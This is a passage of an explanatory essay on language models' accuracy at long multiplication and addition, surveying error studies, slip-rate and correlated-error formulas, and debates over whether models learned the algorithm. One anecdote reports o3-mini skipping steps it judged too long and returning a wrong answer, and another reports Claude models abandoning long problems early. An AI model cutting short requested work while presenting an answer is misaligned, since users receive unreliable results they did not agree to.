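The scores in the October 2026 study by Bolton and colleagues look the worst next to Anand's, but the study was designed to examine errors, so it needed models that make many of them. Bolton and colleagues tested five open models small enough to run on modest hardware, gave each a bare prompt such as "47 × 36 =", and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer, which is too few for any written working.

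The 16,991 problems include every possible pair up to two digits by two digits (2×2) and random samples of larger sizes up to 3×4. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. These averages depend heavily on the mix of problem sizes, since almost half of the problems are 2×2.

The errors of Qwen3.5-2B were far from random:

- Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.
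- When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was even where the correct one was even, or odd where the correct one was odd, in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Chance would give about 44%.
- In the two highest columns, for ten thousands and hundred thousands, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a mistaken carry.

This model evidently had partial information about digits that it got wrong, often including whether the correct digit was odd or even. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this parity pattern, so it may not be typical of language models. Accuracy also fell as the number of columns with a carry rose. A problem such as 40 × 22, which has no carries, was easier than 99 × 55, which has three.

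Testing every problem up to a given size can also reveal mistakes that average accuracy hides. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. There are 100 problems in which both numbers are from 1 to 10. A model with 99% accuracy would be expected to miss one of them, so its horizon would be below 10. In the paper's tests of Qwen2.5 models, accuracy and the horizon both tended to rise with model size. Larger models also made more errors of exactly 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100, much as a person might when doing long multiplication.

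### Twenty digits and more

The most striking result for long numbers is also among the least documented. *GPT 5.5 aces 20x20 multiplication that o3 couldn't handle*, a May 2026 Hacker News post by marojejian, pointed to a test that someone had posted on X. A 20×20 problem has nearly five times as many digit products as a 9×9 problem. marojejian called the result "tremendous progress in a year" and argued that a model could hardly have memorised such long calculations, except in the sense of having learned the algorithm.

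The argument about memorisation is sound, but "aces" is not an accuracy figure. The Hacker News post doesn't state how many problems GPT-5.5 was given, what reasoning setting it used, or whether it had access to code.

A developer's informal account from April 2026 covers much longer numbers. The developer spent about $100 running Anthropic's models on multiplications and posted a summary written by Claude Opus. On a 37×37-digit problem, Claude Sonnet was still breaking up the numbers when the developer stopped it after 15 minutes. Claude Opus made real attempts at problems up to about 50×50 digits and used 112,000 tokens on one of them, or about 45 tokens per digit product. At 80×80 digits, it stopped after 330 tokens and returned an empty answer.

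The summary gives no accuracy for any of these lengths. It shows the early stopping that Dalton saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at far longer numbers. An accuracy grid for these lengths would have to separate wrong products from problems the model declined to work through, because both score zero.

None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models in December 2026. The newest models with scores are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, which Anand tested on seven multiplication problems.

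## Reliable execution of the algorithm, or failure at longer numbers?

GPT-4o began to struggle at about four digits, o1 at about nine and o3-mini at about 13. By June 2026, three models got every attempt right in *LLM Mental Math*, including the 9×9 problem. This progress could mean that models now follow a correct procedure but make occasional mistakes, which are more likely on longer problems because those take more steps. It could also mean that models never learned a general procedure, only methods that work up to some length, and that newer models' methods work for longer numbers.

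If a model slips occasionally, its accuracy should fall smoothly as the number of steps grows, its work should be sound apart from isolated mistakes, and making it write out every step should help. If its method works only up to some length, accuracy should drop abruptly beyond that length, and making it write out every step should help little.

### How rare slips have to be

Suppose a model uses the school method, gets each of the n² digit products wrong with probability e, and never corrects a mistake. If the slips are independent of one another, the chance that the whole answer is right is

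accuracy = (1 − e)^(n²)

Solving for e gives the slip rate that a given accuracy allows:

| Accuracy | Digit products | Slip rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at 4×4 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 50% at 9×9 | 81 | 0.85% |
| 50% at 13×13 | 169 | 0.41% |
| 99% at 20×20 | 400 | 0.0025% |

This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored exactly 50% at 4, 9 and 13 digits, and the formula ignores slips in the additions. But it shows that a model that already knows the method can move from four digits to nine just by slipping a fifth as often. We therefore can't tell from the failure boundary alone whether models have learned the method. Becoming reliable is also much harder than moving the boundary to longer numbers. Going from 50% at 13×13 to 99% at 20×20 means cutting the slip rate by a factor of about 160.

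In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for long tasks in general. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has probability s of completing H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a large jump in ability. For example, raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps the model completes half the time, from about 69 to 138.

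GPT-4's scores with written steps don't fit the formula. Its 77% on 4×4 implies a slip rate of 1.6%, which would give 67% on 5×5 and 45% on 7×7, but the measured scores were 44% and 3%. Those scores imply slip rates of 3.2% and 6.9%, so GPT-4 either became less reliable at the same steps or stopped following the procedure properly.

### Why accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models become less reliable over successive steps even when told exactly what to do. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

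Accuracy on individual turns also declined. To find out why, the team replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of these numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate it would get 96% of 20×20-digit products right, if a digit product were no harder than one of these additions. This assumption is generous because long multiplication requires each digit to end up in the right column, whereas the numbers in the dictionary task can be added in any order.

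Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the assumption of independent slips. A formula of that kind fitted their data poorly, and they give a reason. A model uses the same attention parameters at every step, so a flaw that disturbs one step tends to disturb the others. In their account, small errors accumulate as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token only when the total passes a threshold. This leads to

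accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. For q = 2 it reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The difference from independent slips is easiest to see in a task whose steps grow in proportion to its length:

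| If accuracy is 50% at some length | At half that length | At twice that length |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 71% | 25% |
| Correlated errors, q = 2 | 94% | 16% |

When errors are correlated, accuracy stays high at first and then falls steeply as the numbers get longer. A model that follows the same procedure at every length could therefore still show a fairly sudden collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning enabled and usually with 200 problems at each length. One task was to multiply 7869 by longer and longer numbers, and the results for all three models fit the curve well. They take this as evidence against the view in "Faith and Fate" that transformers can't compose many simple steps. The fit may be weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many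 smooth declines.

The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split each number into a list of digits, process the lists in a fixed way and print every intermediate result. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently carry out one procedure at many lengths, but it did not do so consistently by default.

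Keeping track of each digit's place also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7 and the powers of x show each digit's place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, gives a theoretical argument that these models must eventually fail on longer problems. A carry is a sudden jump, which a network can only approximate. If each step can magnify an existing error by a factor L greater than 1, an initial error ε can grow to as much as L^k × ε after k steps. With L = 2 and ε = 0.001, the error can exceed 1, a whole digit, after ten steps. The survey concludes that a network with a fixed number of layers can't keep up as k increases.

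This applies best to direct answers, where the whole calculation stays inside the network. When a model writes a digit, it chooses one of ten symbols, and a small internal error disappears if the choice is right. Raju and Netrapalli describe this as a form of error correction and an advantage of reasoning in words and digits. The bound is also a worst case, so it doesn't establish how fast errors grow in practice.

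### The mistakes in long additions

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February, looked at the wrong answers themselves. They gave each model 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy dropped well below 100% on long numbers for every model that did not run code. Most of the mistakes were of two kinds:

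- In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number by a few places. For 555,555 + 123,456 it might write the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456. The study counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a shifted sum.
- In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. An answer to 10 + 19 that starts with 3 is an example.

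Carry errors and misaligned numbers together explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

Both kinds of error look like faulty execution of long addition. A model that produces six or more correct digits of a shifted sum has added properly, but in the wrong columns. The carry errors occurred largely independently of one another. Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many the model got right before its first carry error. If the model fails at each close carry independently with probability p, the chance of exactly i successes before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The results were close to this formula, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than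 expected at the last close carry.

Other results fit less well with a single procedure and a constant slip rate. Accuracy sometimes rose with length, and GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a 21-digit number becomes seven full groups but a 20-digit number ends with a group of two. This grouping should not affect a procedure that works on single digits. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use "error-prone strategies" and have not found a reliable way to add.

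The study is limited as evidence about multiplication because it tested only addition, asked for just the answer and used models from 2024 and 2025. Bolton and colleagues also found that a related explanation of addition errors, in which noise inside the network pushes a carry across the boundary between two digits, does not extend to multiplication. When they tested it on Qwen3.5-2B's products of two 2-digit numbers, its best fit was worse than a flat line. This may be because carries are much larger in multiplication. Adding two numbers never carries more than 1, whereas the tens column of 99 × 99 carries 17.

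### Deng's student and Marcus's calculator

In a University of Waterloo interview, Deng argues that a language model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't multiply ten-digit numbers, while a high school student who has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers easily can, because the student understands the principle. He sees o1's trouble with long multiplication as a sign of the same weakness.

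The student would know how to multiply ten-digit numbers but might still get many of the problems wrong. Someone who slips on 1% of digit products would get 44% of 9×9 problems right, 37% of 10×10 problems and 2% of 20×20 problems. A teacher could tell from the written work whether the student knew the method, but OpenAI hid most of o1's written work. Deng's description fits the fine-tuned GPT-3 in "Faith and Fate", which was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. It is unclear whether the description fits o1, because OpenAI has not disclosed which lengths o1 trained on.

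A model may also fail because it skips steps of an algorithm it can carry out, as one user's experience with o3-mini suggests. The user asked the model, at its high reasoning setting, to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and then apply it to 13-digit numbers. It replied that carrying out all the steps would take a long time, and gave a wrong answer. When the user insisted on every step, it got the product right.

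This is a single anecdote, and luck could explain it. If o3-mini got half of such problems right, a wrong answer followed by a right one would happen a quarter of the time. The informal test of o1 with a prompt that required the school method suggests the opposite, since o1 failed at shorter numbers than in Deng's grid. A proper test would use several hundred problems of the same length, with and without the instruction to write every step.

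Gary Marcus sets a stricter standard in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (October 2024). He again compares the models with a calculator, whose accuracy would stay at 100%, and notes that even o1's accuracy falls on larger products. (The product of two 9-digit numbers is too long for a pocket calculator's display, but ordinary software can multiply whole numbers of any practical length exactly.) He takes the decline as a sign that the models don't reason with abstract rules.

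In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), Marcus accepts that people also become less accurate on long sums. But he argues that people invented calculators precisely because they make such mistakes, and that an advanced AI shouldn't fail to "carry the one" just because humans sometimes do. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which doesn't excuse a computer with gigabytes of it.

His standard is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a product, but it doesn't settle whether a model has learned the method. Marcus had earlier gone further, writing that MathGLM "never induces such an algorithm". Falling accuracy on longer numbers can't establish that, because a model with the right algorithm and a small chance of error at each step would also get worse. A large memory doesn't prevent such errors if, as Raju and Netrapalli believe, the difficulty lies in picking out the right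 digit among hundreds of similar ones.

The same disagreement came up over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Apple researchers found that reasoning models failed as the number of discs grew, and one of them told Marcus that even supplying the solution algorithm did not help. Marcus took this as confirmation that the models don't reason reliably. Raju and Netrapalli also supplied an algorithm, for a variant of the puzzle, and saw the same collapse, but they concluded that a model that fails even when given the method must be failing at execution. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to Marcus and the Apple study, objects more broadly to enlarging a toy problem until models fail and then inferring a fundamental limit.

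### What ordinary training misses

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to answer 4×4 problems directly, using 80,800 problems with the digits in reverse order. After ordinary training on questions and answers, less than 1% of the products were correct, although about 81% of the individual digits were. A 12-layer network did no better than a two-layer one. Stepwise internalization, which Deng had used on GPT-2, got the two-layer network to 100% of products correct.

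A running total for each column was missing. For the hundreds digit of 347 × 286, the digit products are 7×2, 4×8 and 3×6, which add up to 64. The tens column carries 8, so the total is 72, the digit is 2 and the next carry is 7. Once a network has the 72, it doesn't need to return to the earlier columns.

The successful network computed these totals in two stages. In its first layer, attention heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. In the second layer, other heads collected the products needed for the current column. Using a simple linear formula, Bai and colleagues could read the running total from this network's internal state much more accurately than from that of the network with ordinary training. The network with ordinary training quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later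 the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds.

The two-layer network reached 99% under otherwise ordinary training when it was also rewarded for predicting the running total at each digit. A network of the same size could therefore do the calculation, so the original failure was due to training. But all of these networks trained on 4×4 problems, so the result doesn't show that the mechanism would extend to a fifth digit.

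The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* applies the finding too broadly when it uses it to explain why even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, since reasoning models now do well on much longer numbers. A model that writes out its work can put the 72 in the text and read it back, so it doesn't have to store the total internally. The experiment helps explain why direct answers have improved so little since 2023, but o1's errors beyond nine digits arose in written reasoning. They could have come from slips or from steps that o1 left out. Omitted steps would fit Deng's finding that the number of reasoning tokens grew more slowly than the problem.
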